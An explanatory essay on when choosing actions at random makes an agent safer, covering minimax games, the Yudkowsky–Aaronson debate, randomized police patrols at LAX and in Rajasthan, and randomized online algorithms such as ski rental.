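# When randomness in an agent's choice of actions makes it safer

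## What choosing at random means, and when it cannot help

Randomization means using a chance device, such as a coin, a die or a computer's random-number generator, to choose among several actions. Police commanders randomize patrols so that offenders cannot plan around them. Programmers randomize steps of an algorithm so that no input slows it down every time, and medical researchers randomize which patients get a new drug. Researchers in several fields have also asked whether randomization can make an agent (a person, an organisation or a computer program) safer, meaning that the agent does or suffers less harm.

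An agent's *policy* is the rule that turns its situation into an action. A *deterministic policy* always gives the same action in the same situation. A *randomized policy* assigns a probability to each action and selects one at random. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, and they call choosing one action outright a pure strategy. A ticket inspector with a randomized policy might ride tram line 1 with probability 0.7 and line 2 with probability 0.3. These probabilities can stay the same all year. The *draw* is the line selected on a particular morning.

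Most computer programs generate draws by feeding a starting number, the *seed*, into a fixed formula whose output looks random. The same seed gives the same draws, so anyone with the seed and the program can reproduce the whole sequence. This lets the inspector's supervisor check that the inspector followed the draws, but it would also let a fare dodger predict the inspections.

The device must also be independent of the facts that determine how the actions turn out. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, imagines a traveller who must book either a quick trip with a tight connection or a slow, safe trip, and who has a drawer full of coins of known bias. A coin that landed heads exactly when the tight connection was going to work would be very valuable, but she would be using it as a forecast, not to choose at random. If she uses an ordinary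 coin, she is only choosing to be less certain about her own action than she could be.

### The averaging argument

Suppose two actions have expected losses of 4 and 6, and the agent takes the first with probability p and the second otherwise. Its expected loss is then 4p + 6(1 − p), or 6 − 2p. This is 4 when p is 1 and higher for any smaller p, so choosing at random cannot do better than always taking the first action. The same holds with more actions, because an average of several numbers cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

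The argument also applies to long plans. An agent could make all its random draws in advance and list what it will do in each situation. Each possible list is a deterministic policy, so the randomized policy is a lottery over these lists, and at least one of them does as well as the lottery's average or better.

When two actions tie, the agent may toss a coin to choose between them but has no reason to. If both actions lead to a loss of 5, so does tossing any coin, fair or biased. Zollman notes that this fits everyday life badly, since people will go to some trouble to find a coin and want it to be fair. He also ties the argument to the value of information. In classical decision theory, an agent never gives anything up to avoid free information, so it should not go out of its way to know less about its own actions. An agent that strictly preferred the toss would want to toss again once the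 coin landed, because it would then face an action it ranked below tossing.

The argument has two conditions. The agent needs settled probabilities: one number for the chance of each relevant state of the world, which does not shift in response to the agent's policy. It also needs a complete cost function, in which everything that matters already counts. An agent that meets both never needs to randomize. A traveller who knows the chance of a delay only within a range fails the first condition, and so does anyone whose opponent can predict them. (A driver who cannot remember which junctions are already behind them is a further exception, because such a driver cannot carry out every list.)

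Fairness is a simple example of something a cost function can leave out. In Zollman's example, a parent can attend either a daughter's softball game or a son's concert. Tossing a coin gives the children equal chances, which choosing either event outright does not. If the parent cares about equal chances, a cost function that counts only which event the parent attended is incomplete. The problem returns after the toss, however, because one child has the parent and the other can ask for a second toss.

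### What an opponent changes

The averaging argument assumes that the expected losses stay fixed while the agent chooses. An *adversary*, an opponent who places losses where they hurt the agent most, can change them. The adversary may be real, or an assumption an analyst makes to find the worst case.

Matching pennies is the standard small example. Two players each show one side of a coin. The agent wins 1 from the opponent if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. An agent that always shows heads will lose every round to an opponent who has noticed and shows tails. Always showing tails is just as bad, and so is any fixed sequence of heads and tails, however complicated, once the opponent knows it.

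Suppose the agent shows heads with probability p. Its average cost is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, if the opponent shows heads, and 2p − 1 if the opponent shows tails. Each is the negative of the other, and an opponent who knows p can choose the move that gives the larger one. The *worst-case average cost*, the highest average cost that any permitted move by the opponent can produce, is therefore the absolute value of 1 − 2p. It is 1 for a fixed choice, 0.2 when p is 0.4, and 0 only for a fair coin.

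An agent that plays for that guarantee can miss the chance to win more. Against an opponent who shows heads 70 percent of the time out of habit and never adapts, an agent that always shows heads wins 0.4 a round on average, while an agent that flips a fair coin still breaks even.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a guarantee of this sort exists far beyond matching pennies. His minimax theorem covers games with two players, a finite number of actions for each, and stakes such that one player's loss is the other's gain. Every such game has a value v. The agent has a randomized policy that keeps its average cost at or below v whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has one that keeps it at or above v whatever the agent does. Write x for the agent's probabilities, y for the opponent's, and C(x, y) for the average cost. Then

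min over x of max over y of C(x, y) = max over y of min over x of C(x, y) = v.

The left-hand side is what the agent can secure if it has to reveal its probabilities first, and the middle term is what it can secure if the opponent has to. The two are equal, so an agent with the right probabilities loses nothing by revealing them. This doesn't hold for deterministic policies in matching pennies, where an agent that must commit to a side first loses 1 and an agent that moves second wins 1.

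The averaging argument still holds inside the game. Against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, the agent's average loss is 0 whether it plays heads, tails or any mixture of the two. Its only reason to stay with the fair coin is that an opponent who knew its probabilities could exploit any others.

How much the opponent knows decides the result, as the agent's average cost per round shows:

| What the opponent knows | Agent always shows heads | Agent tosses a fair coin |
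|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and shows each side half the time | 0 | 0 |
| The policy | 1 | 0 |
| The policy and the draw | 1 | 1 |

Randomizing helps only in the middle row. An opponent who learns each draw after the round still belongs there, provided the draws are independent. An opponent who obtains the seed belongs in the bottom row. A 32-bit seed can be found without stealing it, because it has only about 4.3 billion possible values and a computer can test them all against a few dozen past moves. For this reason, a contributor to the online discussion *Can noise have power* said the real worst case for a randomized algorithm is in its random-number generator, unless the user has paid for bits from a genuinely random source.

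### Four meanings of "safer"

People who call a randomized policy safer may have any of four things in mind:

- **Lower average cost**, over the agent's own draws and whatever else is uncertain.
- **Lower worst-case average cost**, as in matching pennies.
- **Lower tail risk**, meaning the chance, or the average size, of the worst outcomes of a single run.
- **A limit respected in every run**, such as "never lose more than 100".

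Choosing at random between two actions can be worse than always taking one of them. Suppose action A always loses exactly 4, while action B loses nothing on 99 days in 100 and 600 on the remaining day, for an average loss of 6. Tossing a fair coin between them gives an average loss of 5 and a 1-in-200 chance of losing 600. That is worse than A on both average loss and tail risk, and it can break a limit of 100 on any single loss, which A never does.

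When the probabilities are fixed, choosing at random cannot reduce tail risk below that of the safest action, just as it cannot reduce average loss below that of the best action. The chance of a disaster under a mixture of actions is a weighted average of the chances under each action, so it is never lower than the smallest of them. The same limit applies to the average size of the worst outcomes. Suppose a coin chooses between actions A and B over many runs. The worst 5 percent of all the runs are at least as bad, on average, as the worst 5 percent of the A runs combined with the worst 5 percent of the B runs, because that combination is also 5 percent of all the runs. The familiar advice to spread one's risks means splitting money between two funds, which is a compromise between them, rather than tossing a coin and putting everything in one.

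Randomizing cannot help an agent meet a limit that must hold in every run, whether or not the agent faces an opponent. A randomized policy always stays within the limit only if every action it might choose does, and in that case the agent could take any one of those actions without randomizing.

Choosing at random can reduce both worst-case average loss and tail risk when an adversary knows the agent's policy but not the outcome of the draw. Over ten rounds of matching pennies, an agent that always shows heads will lose all ten to this adversary, while an agent that flips a fair coin each round has a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing all ten. The second agent will still lose about half its rounds, so flipping a coin doesn't help an agent that must not lose even one.

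### The case against randomness

E. T. Jaynes, a physicist and a leading advocate of Bayesian probability, suspected that randomizing was always a substitute for thinking. He wrote that wherever a randomized method exists, "there is a nonrandomized way that delivers better performance but requires more thought." The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted him with approval in 2008 and developed the view into a general argument.

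In *Worse Than Random* (2008), Yudkowsky considers a push-button lock that takes four numbers, each with 20 possible values, which makes 160,000 combinations. Trying random combinations is better than trying 0-0-0-0 forever, but the randomness doesn't deserve the credit. Recognizing the improvement requires knowing that the combination stays fixed, so a failed try will fail again. The same knowledge supports a better method, trying the combinations in order, which takes about 80,000 tries on average and never more than 160,000. Random guessing takes 160,000 tries on average, and has about a 37 percent chance of still not having opened the lock after that many.

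Yudkowsky draws a general rule from this. Adding noise can improve a method only if some step of the method was doing worse than random, and anyone who can identify that step can usually repair it directly. He applies the rule to search programs that move to a neighbouring solution with a probability that depends on its quality. To improve such a search, a programmer adjusts the formula that sets the probabilities rather than looking for a purer source of noise. Yudkowsky allows two exceptions. Randomness can stop another intelligence from working against the agent, and it can save computation when using all of one's knowledge would take too much.

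*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008), which he published a day later, takes on a harder example, in which a proof appears to favour the coin. An algorithm must make a series of yes-or-no predictions with advice from n "experts", which are simply other prediction rules. Each expert starts with a weight of 1, and the algorithm halves that weight whenever the expert is wrong. The deterministic version predicts whichever answer has more weight behind it. When it makes a mistake, at least half the total weight was wrong, so the halving removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes the total is at most n(3/4)^M. It is also at least (1/2)^m, the remaining weight of the best expert, who has made m mistakes. Putting the two together gives

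M ≤ 2.41(m + log₂ n).

The randomized version predicts "yes" with a probability equal to the share of the weight behind "yes". Its expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39m + 2 ln n, where n is the number of experts and m is the number of mistakes the best expert makes. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 10 mistakes, this limit is about 19, compared with about 34 for the deterministic version.

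Yudkowsky's explanation is that the two proofs assume different opponents. The deterministic ceiling must hold even if the environment repeatedly arranges for slightly more than half the weight to be wrong. The randomized ceiling must hold against the same environment, except that it cannot see the random draw. If a quantum device produces the random string and whoever picks the examples gets a copy, the algorithm makes exactly the same predictions as before, but the better guarantee no longer holds. Yudkowsky predicted that the deterministic version would do better on real problems, where nobody is anticipating the algorithm's predictions. A commenter simulated experts with independent errors and found that it did, and that both versions stayed well below their ceilings. The simulation had no adversary, so it bears only on the case that the averaging argument had already settled.

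Yudkowsky also objected that a smaller worst-case bound on errors does not prove better performance, since two algorithms with very different bounds might both make eight errors. That is true in general, but here an adversary can make the deterministic algorithm perform worse. Suppose one expert always answers "yes" and another always answers "no". As in matching pennies, an adversary who knows the deterministic algorithm can make every one of its predictions wrong, for 100 mistakes in 100 rounds, while the better expert makes at most 50. The randomized version makes at most about 71 mistakes in expectation.

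### Aaronson's reply

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson replied in the comments on that post. He fully accepted the averaging argument that if the probabilities of the inputs are fixed, some deterministic method does at least as well as any randomized one. He disagreed about cases where nobody knows the probabilities of the inputs.

In one example, a string of n bits contains exactly n/4 1s, all in the left half or all in the right half, and the task is to find out which half. Any deterministic method inspects the bits in an order that an adversary can work out, so the adversary can put 0s in the first n/4 places inspected. Both answers are then still possible, and the method needs at least n/4 + 1 looks. A method that inspects bits at random finds a 1 with probability 1/4 at each look, so it needs 4 looks on average, whatever the string. For a million bits, that is an average of 4 looks,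 compared with at least 250,001 for the deterministic method in the worst case. Both methods give a certain answer, because a single 1 shows which half contains them all.

Several commenters objected that he was comparing a worst case with an average. One of them explained the difference by treating the program as having two inputs, the problem and the noise. Yudkowsky's worst case was the worst combination of problem and noise, while Aaronson's was the worst problem, averaged over the noise. The difference can be tiny in practice, since the chance that 100 random looks all miss is about 3 in 10 trillion.

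Bad inputs can also arise without anyone intending harm. Quicksort, a common sorting method, picks one item from a list, divides the others into smaller and larger, and repeats the process on each part. A version that always picks the first item does worst on a list that is already in order, and such lists come up often. On an ordered list of 1,000 items, it makes 499,500 comparisons, while a version that picks at random averages about 11,000. One commenter argued that this is to be expected in general, because a simple rule tends to have a simple worst input, and simple inputs are common.

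All this concerns how a random draw affects losses when inputs are unknown or hostile. Whether randomness makes computation more powerful is a separate question. The proof that L = BPL, one of the OpenAI results of October 2026 that Aaronson (2026) highlighted in *The Mathocalypse*, shows that it adds no power when memory is very small.

By the end of the exchange, Yudkowsky and Aaronson agreed on the mathematics. Yudkowsky asked only that people replace "in the worst case" with a franker phrase about a superintelligent adversary who can read everything except the random bits. He wrote that once you know your probability distribution, you should work from that. Aaronson replied that this was "an enormous 'once'", because a programmer usually has only a vague idea of what inputs will arrive. Yudkowsky still expected that if an environment was too regular to pass for random, its regularities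 would be worth exploiting.

He has a point about sorted lists. A programmer who knows about them can make quicksort pick the middle item instead of the first, and the lists will not change in response. But an opponent who can read the new rule will look for a list that makes quicksort slow again.

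## Patrols at Los Angeles airport and police checkpoints in Rajasthan

People who plan to attack an airport can watch it for weeks first. The police have too few officers to guard every entrance, so if they follow a routine, a patient watcher can learn when each entrance is unguarded. Researchers model this as a *Stackelberg security game*, in which a defender commits to a policy and an attacker learns it before choosing a target. In *Game Theory for Security*, Tambe, Jain and colleagues describe the usual version, in which the attacker knows how likely each target is to have a guard but not where the guards will be on a given day.

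### One guard and two buildings

Suppose a defender has one guard and two buildings. The defender loses 10 from a successful attack on the first building and 5 from one on the second, and the attacker gains the same amount. An attack on a guarded building fails, and the defender loses nothing.

If the guard always stands at the first building, the attacker goes to the second and the defender loses 5. Choosing the building by a fair coin toss each morning is no better, because the attacker then goes to the first building and finds it unguarded half the time, so the defender still loses 5 on average.

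If the guard stands at the first building with probability p, the average loss is 10(1 − p) when the attacker goes there and 5p when the attacker goes to the second building. The attacker will pick the building with the larger average loss, so the defender does best when the two are equal, at p = 2/3, where the average loss is 3.33. By the minimax theorem, publishing this probability does not increase the defender's average loss.

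The two-thirds policy lowers the average loss but makes a loss of 10 possible, because an attack on the first building succeeds one time in three. A defender who always guards that building can never lose 10.

The benefit of randomizing depends on keeping the draw secret. An attacker who learns each morning where the guard is will go to the other building. The defender then loses 5 on two-thirds of days and 10 on the rest. Its average loss is 6.67, compared with 5 if it never randomized.

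| Policy | Average loss if the attacker knows the probabilities | Average loss if the attacker also knows the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Always guard the first building | 5 | 5 |
| Toss a fair coin | 5 | 7.50 |
| Guard the first with probability 2/3 | 3.33 | 6.67 |

If leaks let the attacker see the draw on a fraction λ of days, the two-thirds policy loses 3.33(1 + λ) on average, which reaches 5 when λ is one half. No other probability does better while λ is below one half, but above that the defender should go back to guarding the first building every day.

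With two buildings, the best policy guards each in proportion to its value, but this is not always true with more. Suppose there is a third building worth 1. Guarding in proportion to value would put the guard at the first building 10 days in 16, and an attacker who went there would gain 3.75 on average. The best policy keeps the probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 for the first two buildings and never guards the third, because an attacker prefers an average of 3.33 to a certain 1. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) point out in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* that weighting targets by value ignores how an intelligent attacker will respond to the weights.

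### When the two sides want different things

An attacker's gain is rarely the exact mirror of the defender's loss. Even an attacker whom the police catch may value the publicity. Security games therefore give each target four payoffs: one for each side if the target has a guard when the attack comes, and one for each side if it doesn't. (Payoffs here are rewards, so higher is better.)

In an example from Jain and colleagues, the defender gets 5 for stopping an attack and −20 for failing to stop it, while the attacker gets −10 if stopped and 30 if not. If the target has a guard with probability c, the attacker's average payoff is −10c + 30(1 − c), or 30 − 40c, which is negative when c is above 3/4. An attacker who can stay at home will then do so, even though the target can be unguarded on almost one day in four.

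Even in these games, committing to probabilities never leaves the defender worse off than moving at the same time as the attacker, according to a result by von Stengel and Zamir that Jain and colleagues cite.

However, a small change in the guard's probabilities can greatly change the defender's payoff. Tambe and colleagues give an example with one guard and two targets. The attacker values the targets equally, getting 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The defender gets 10 for stopping an attack on the first target and 0 for failing to. At the second, it gets 0 for stopping an attack and −10 for failing. The attacker goes wherever the guard is less likely to be. If the guard is at the first target with probability 0.49, the attacker goes there and the defender's average payoff is 4.9. At 0.51, the attacker switches to the second target and the average payoff is −5.1.

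At exactly 0.5 the attacker has no preference, and the standard solution, the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, assumes that it will choose the target the defender prefers. This assumption is usually defended on the grounds that the defender can always adjust the probabilities slightly, here to 0.49, to break the tie. But the defender has to know what the attacker wants in order to know which way to adjust them, and the police can only estimate this. If the attacker found the second target even slightly more attractive than estimated, it could still choose the target the defender didn't want it to choose at 0.49.

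### ARMOR and IRIS

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have based schedules on such a game since August 2007. The program they use, ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes), chooses which inbound roads get vehicle checkpoints and which terminals the bomb-sniffing dogs patrol. Jain and colleagues developed it at the University of Southern California. By January 2009, officers had inspected 285,589 vehicles at checkpoints ARMOR had scheduled.

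Before ARMOR, officers moved the checkpoints through the roads in a cycle, with some random changes. Jain and colleagues studied the old schedules and found that no checkpoint had ever been in the same place two days running. Anyone who passed a checkpoint on Monday therefore knew of one road that would be clear on Tuesday. The officers had tried to be unpredictable, but psychologists have long known that people are bad at producing random sequences.

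An officer enters into ARMOR how many checkpoints or dog teams are available and for how many days. The program already has a list of roads and terminals, and formulas from security experts that calculate payoffs from passenger loads, the cost of the buildings and the publicity an attacker would gain. It also allows for several types of attacker. For example, the police might assign a 20 percent chance to a well-financed group and 80 percent to amateurs. For each time slot, the program works out the best probability of guarding each target, assuming that every type of attacker will know these probabilities. It then uses them to draw a schedule at random, which it shows in a spreadsheet.

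Officers can override the draw by forcing a checkpoint (when the state governor is flying, for instance), forbidding one, or requiring at least one in a given period. Tambe and colleagues warn that such constraints can make a schedule much worse without the user realizing it. Officers can also ask for a fresh draw, but an officer who kept rejecting schedules because they repeated a road would bring back the pattern that ARMOR was meant to remove.

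In practice, officers have rarely used these powers. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues write in *Security Applications* that including them mattered mainly for winning the police's confidence. The developers also learned not to plan patrols in too much detail. Dog handlers disliked an early version that did so, and responded better to schedules that let them react to events.

The US Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts undercover officers on passenger flights, began a trial of a related program called IRIS (Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling) in October 2009. Its problem is much larger, because there are tens of thousands of flights a day and each marshal needs a series of flights that ends in the home city and leaves time to change planes. One week in one test region had 2,571 flights, which would have required entering 10,284 payoffs. The developers instead asked officials to rate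 attributes of flights, which reduced the number of entries to 114.

Both programs run on computers that have no network connection. A finished schedule is a list of draws, and an attacker who got hold of one would be in the right-hand column of the table above. Jain and colleagues list insiders among the threats to both agencies, and an insider does not need a network to read a roster. (Police can keep a seed secret in advance and still let a supervisor check the draw later.)

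### Evidence from the airport

Jain and colleagues compared ARMOR's dog patrols with a uniform policy, which sends dogs to all terminals with equal probability. They used four games built from the airport's data and measured the defender's average payoff:

| Policy | Dog teams | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6 | −1.47 |
| Game-based | 3 | 1.11 |
| Game-based | 5 | 3.38 |
| Game-based | 6 | 4.41 |

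Some of this result was certain in advance. The simulated attacker knew the probabilities and chose the best target by the same payoffs that the program had used. The program finds the best policy against that attacker, so a uniform policy with the same number of dogs could not have done better. The simulation did show how large the difference was, with three teams placed by the game doing better than six placed uniformly. In a similar test for the air marshals, with invented payoffs, the uniform policy achieved 81 percent of IRIS's score in the largest region.

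In another simulation, the attacker knew less and had to infer the police's habits from up to 100 days of watching. The police had one checkpoint to place on one of five roads. To imitate the old schedules, Jain and colleagues tried a strict cycle and a uniform policy that never used the same road two days in a row. The attacker could exploit both with simple pattern recognition, and both did worse than the game-based policy.

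Real attackers may not calculate so well. In laboratory games against human players, ARMOR's methods performed well, but the results suggested that a defender could do better by exploiting people's predictable mistakes. The US Coast Guard has used a later program, PROTECT, in the port of Boston since April 2011. Its developers replaced the perfectly rational attacker with a simulated attacker that is more likely to choose a better target but sometimes chooses a worse one.

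The field evidence is much weaker. Officers at the airport's checkpoints detected 4 drug-related offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, the first full year with it. Firearm violations rose too. Jain and colleagues caution against drawing too many conclusions, because many things changed at once, including the number of checkpoints. They still say the checkpoints "appear to be effective".

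Even a well-controlled comparison of arrests would be hard to interpret. In the game, the police do best when the attacker stays away, so a policy that deterred everyone would produce no arrests. People carrying drugs to the airport had probably not watched the roads for weeks, so catching more of them is weak evidence of how the policy would work against an attacker who had.

Jain and colleagues suggest that the most conclusive evidence may be that the agencies adopted the programs and kept using them. That shows the schedules were practical and that experienced officers thought them better than their own schedules, but not that they prevented an attack. Pita and colleagues explain that nobody has run a controlled trial because agencies keep security data secret, withholding the best available protection for an experiment would be unethical, and researchers cannot control the number of planned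 attacks.

### A trial with drunk drivers

Drunk driving is common enough to study with a controlled trial. In 2010 and 2011, police in the Indian state of Rajasthan worked with economists to test two ways of placing sobriety checkpoints. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The trial covered 223 police stations, 40 of them in a 2010 pilot. The researchers randomly assigned 76 stations to a control group, where surveyors saw police run a checkpoint on only seven of the 925 nights they spent there.

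Before the assignment, each local police chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. At 75 stations, officers set up checkpoints only at the best place and, as far as possible, on the best day of the week. At another 72 stations, they moved among all three places on random days, following a schedule the researchers had drawn up in advance. The checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 p.m., one to three times a week, for one to three months. Surveyors found that only about 63 percent of the scheduled checkpoints took place.

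Banerjee and colleagues compared night-time accidents and deaths for police stations in the campaign with those for the control group, during the campaign and for 90 days afterwards. They counted accidents and deaths across each station's whole area, so the data still included crashes involving drivers who had moved to another road in the area.

| | Change in night accidents | Change in night deaths |
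|---|---|---|
| Rotating sites | −35% | −36% |
| Fixed site | −8% (not significant) | −22% (not significant) |
| p-value for rotating against fixed | 0.013 | 0.487 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods worked equally well. The trial therefore gives good evidence that rotation prevented more accidents, but not that it prevented more deaths. The fall in deaths at the rotating stations is itself uncertain, with a p-value just under 0.08. Rotation prevented about one night accident per station every three months.

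People often quote smaller reductions of 17 percent in accidents and 25 percent in deaths from this trial. The paper's abstract attributes these to rotating checkpoints, but the body of the paper reports them as averages across all stations that ran checkpoints. The estimates have also changed over time. The researchers registered the trial in 2017, years after it ended, and the AEA RCT Registry's *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* gives reductions of 29 percent in accidents and 30 percent in deaths for the rotating stations.

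The number of drunk drivers caught helps to explain the difference. Although the fixed checkpoints were at the best sites, the rotating ones caught about 10 percent more drunk drivers, a difference that was not statistically significant. The number caught per night at fixed sites fell as the weeks passed and was lower where police ran checkpoints more often, while at rotating sites it hardly changed. This is consistent with drivers learning where the police stood and taking other roads.

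Drivers did not simply move to the second-ranked road, however. About a week after the campaign, police at 109 stations ran one last checkpoint there. Stations that had rotated their checkpoints caught 63 percent fewer drunk drivers than control stations. Fixed-site stations, which had never checked that road, caught an estimated 32 percent fewer, though with a wide margin of error. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that drivers who met a checkpoint on the main road expected another on the second and tried the third instead.

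The trial cannot separate the benefit of randomness from the benefit of covering more roads. The rotating stations' checkpoints covered three roads rather than one, and drivers could not predict which road it would be. Stations that used the three roads in a strict weekly order might have done just as well, at least until drivers worked out the order, but the trial had no such group.

*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes a trial in Chile that tested predictability more directly. Inspectors visited vendors who sold hake illegally, and mystery shoppers checked what was still on sale. Inspections on a predictable schedule reduced illegal sales less than unpredictable ones did. More frequent inspections also worked less well. According to a Cato Institute brief on the trial, also titled *Slippery Fish*, frequent visits apparently helped vendors learn the inspectors' routine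 sooner, and they hid and froze more of their fish.

### When announcing the location works better

Police sometimes deter more people by saying exactly where they will be. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used speeding drivers to explain why. Suppose there are 100 miles of road and 10 police cars, each able to watch one mile. Each mile of speeding is worth 50 to a driver, and a driver caught speeding pays 200.

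If the police hide the cars at random, a driver who speeds expects to pay 200 × 10/100 = 20 per mile. That is less than 50, so everyone speeds on all 100 miles. If the police announce where the cars are, drivers slow down on those 10 miles and speed on the other 90, so revealing the random choice reduces speeding in this case.

If the fine is raised to 600, secrecy works better than announcing where the cars are. Drivers who don't know the locations face an expected fine of 60 for each mile on which they speed, so they slow down everywhere. With an announcement, they would slow down on only 10 of the 100 miles. In general, with G cars, Z miles, a fine K and a gain V from speeding on a mile, secrecy deters drivers everywhere if KG/Z is greater than V. If KG/Z is smaller than V, secrecy deters nobody, but announcing the locations still protects G miles as long as K is greater than V.

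Lazear was mainly interested in school tests. If some students find learning so hard that they won't study material that has only a small chance of being on the test, telling them what the test will cover at least gets them to learn that part.

Announcing the guarded location would not help the guard with two buildings, because the attacker strikes only once and can always choose the unguarded building. Lazear's drivers decide whether to speed on each mile separately, and slowing down on one does not make them speed more on another. Where offenders can switch roads, as Rajasthan's drunk drivers could, announcing a checkpoint's location may only help them avoid it.

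Police can also choose a location at random and then announce it. In 2010, the economists Eeckhout, Persico and Petra Todd showed that such crackdowns can be the best policy for several police goals, and found support in Belgian traffic-police data. In Lazear's example, though, the randomness adds nothing, because announcing the same 10 miles every day would deter just as much speeding as announcing a new random 10.

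Banerjee and colleagues used their data to estimate how drivers learn, and then simulated campaigns of 20 checkpoints per station within 120 days. For drivers who had never experienced such a campaign, the best plan lasted 100 days, with 40 percent of checkpoints on the main road. It cut drunk driving by 67 percent, or by 72 percent if the police announced that a campaign was starting. For drivers who already knew how the police usually ran these campaigns, the best plan lasted 20 days, with 90 percent of checkpoints on the main road, and cut drunk driving by 97 percent. The other 10 percent of checkpoints still mattered, because without them drivers would have known that the side roads had no checkpoints.

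These percentages are based on rough estimates. Much of the result depends on a driver's loss from meeting a checkpoint, estimated at 72,130 in the model's units with a standard error of 63,014. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, 2019), an earlier version of the study, put the best campaign at 82 days for inexperienced drivers and 21 for experienced ones. The contrast between long and short campaigns appears in both versions.

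When drivers were experienced and the campaign was announced, the simulated campaign ended drunk driving, as long as every road had some chance of a checkpoint. The simulated drivers knew that a campaign had begun, but not which road the police would choose that night. Banerjee and colleagues compare the announced campaign to the practice of many US police forces, which publish the exact place and time of each checkpoint. This gives drivers much more information than they had in the simulation. In December 2018, for example, the Connecticut State Police announced a checkpoint at a particular junction in the town of Oxford from 7 p.m. to 3 a.m., so anyone who read the announcement could take another road.

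## Renting or buying skis when the length of the season is unknown

A skier who has no idea how long the season will last may want a guarantee that holds for every length. One way to get it is to plan as if an opponent were choosing the length, even though no one is. Computer scientists do this for *online* problems, in which an agent must make irreversible decisions before it sees what comes next.

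Ski rental is the standard small example. Renting skis costs 1 a day, and buying them costs B, after which skiing is free. The skier learns how long the season is only when it ends. The same choice arises whenever someone can either keep paying a small cost or pay a large one once, as when a company decides whether to rent computers by the hour or buy them.

A skier who knew the length of the season in advance would rent throughout if it were shorter than B days and buy on the first day if it were longer. *Competitive analysis* compares a policy with this ideal. The policy's *competitive ratio* is its cost divided by the ideal cost, at the season length that makes this ratio highest. For a randomized policy, the cost is the average over the skier's own random choices.

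### When buying costs two days' rent

Suppose renting costs 1 per day and buying costs B = 2. A skier who buys on day one pays 2, which is twice the ideal cost if the season lasts one day. A skier who rents on day one and buys on day two pays 1 for a one-day season and 3 for any longer one, which is at most 1.5 times the ideal cost. No deterministic policy has a lower worst-case ratio, because buying on day three or later can cost at least 4 when the ideal is 2, and a skier who never buys may have to pay rent all winter.

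Suppose the skier buys on day one with probability p and otherwise on day two. The average ratio is 1 + p for a one-day season and (3 − p)/2 for a longer one. Both equal 4/3 when p is 1/3.

| Policy | Ratio for a one-day season | Ratio for a longer season |
|---|---|---|
| Buy on day one | 2 | 1 |
| Buy on day two | 1 | 1.5 |
| Buy on day one with probability 1/3, otherwise on day two | 4/3 on average | 4/3 on average |

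No randomized policy can beat 4/3. To see why, suppose the season lasts one day with probability 1/3 and 100 days otherwise. Buying on day one then has an average ratio of 4/3, buying on day two also has 4/3, and every other deterministic policy does worse. By the averaging argument, a lottery over these policies cannot do better than 4/3 either. (Computer scientists call this method of proof Yao's principle.)

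A skier who knows the probability q that the season will last one day rather than all winter does not need to randomize. Buying at once costs 2, and waiting until day two to buy costs 3 − 2q on average. The skier should buy at once if q is below one half and wait if q is above one half.

### Why the probabilities rise from day to day

For a general price B, the best deterministic policy is to rent for B − 1 days and buy on day B, which has a ratio of 2 − 1/B. The best randomized policy has a ratio of

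C = 1 / (1 − (1 − 1/B)^B),

according to formulas in *Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms* (Christianson, Sun and colleagues, 2024). When B is 10, these are 1.9 and about 1.54. As B grows, they approach 2 and e/(e − 1), or about 1.58.

The best probability of buying on day i, for days 1 to B, is (C/B)(1 − 1/B)^(B − i). When B is 10, it rises from about 6 percent on the first day to 15 percent on the tenth. Buying early is good in a long season, and buying late is good in a short one (Dinitz, Im and colleagues, 2023, *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental*). These probabilities give every season length the same average ratio. If one length had a higher ratio than the others, the opponent would choose it, and the skier could do better by moving some probability to earlier or later days.

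The exponential shape is easiest to derive when time is continuous. Measure time so that buying costs 1 and renting costs 1 per unit of time. Let f(x) be the probability density of buying at time x, and R(x) the probability that the skier is still renting then. If the season lasts a moment dx longer, the skier's average cost rises by (f(x) + R(x))dx, because the skier either buys in that moment or pays rent for it. The ideal cost rises by dx. To keep the ratio at a constant α, the skier needs

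f(x) + R(x) = α.

R(x) falls at the rate f(x), so f(x) must rise at the rate f(x), which makes f an exponential. Since the probabilities from time 0 to time 1 must add up to 1, f(x) = e^x/(e − 1). At time 1 nobody is still renting, so α = f(1) = e/(e − 1).

### Opponents who see the purchase

So far, the length of the season has been fixed before the skier draws a day to buy. An opponent who could see the purchase would end the season right after it. With B at 2, the skier who buys on day one with probability 1/3 would then pay 8/3 on average, against an average ideal cost of 5/3. The resulting ratio of 1.6 is worse than the 1.5 from always buying on day two.

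In matching pennies, an opponent gains nothing from seeing the agent's past random draws, because each round starts afresh. In ski rental, past draws are useful to an opponent because the skier cannot undo a purchase. In *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues describe an online problem as a series of requests, each of which the agent must answer before seeing the next, and distinguish three kinds of adversary.

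- An **oblivious adversary** knows the agent's policy but must fix all the requests before the agent makes any draw. The agent's cost is compared with the ideal cost of answering those requests.
- An **adaptive online adversary** chooses each request after seeing the agent's earlier answers, but must also answer each request itself at once. The agent's cost is compared with the adversary's.
- An **adaptive offline adversary** also chooses each request after seeing the earlier answers, but gives its own answers at the end, with hindsight. The comparison is again with the ideal cost.

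Against an oblivious adversary, randomness can help far more in paging than in ski rental. In paging, a computer with room for k pages in its fast memory must choose which one to remove when it needs another. Randomness lowers the best ratio from k to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, or roughly ln k. With room for 100 pages, the ratio falls from 100 to about 5.2.

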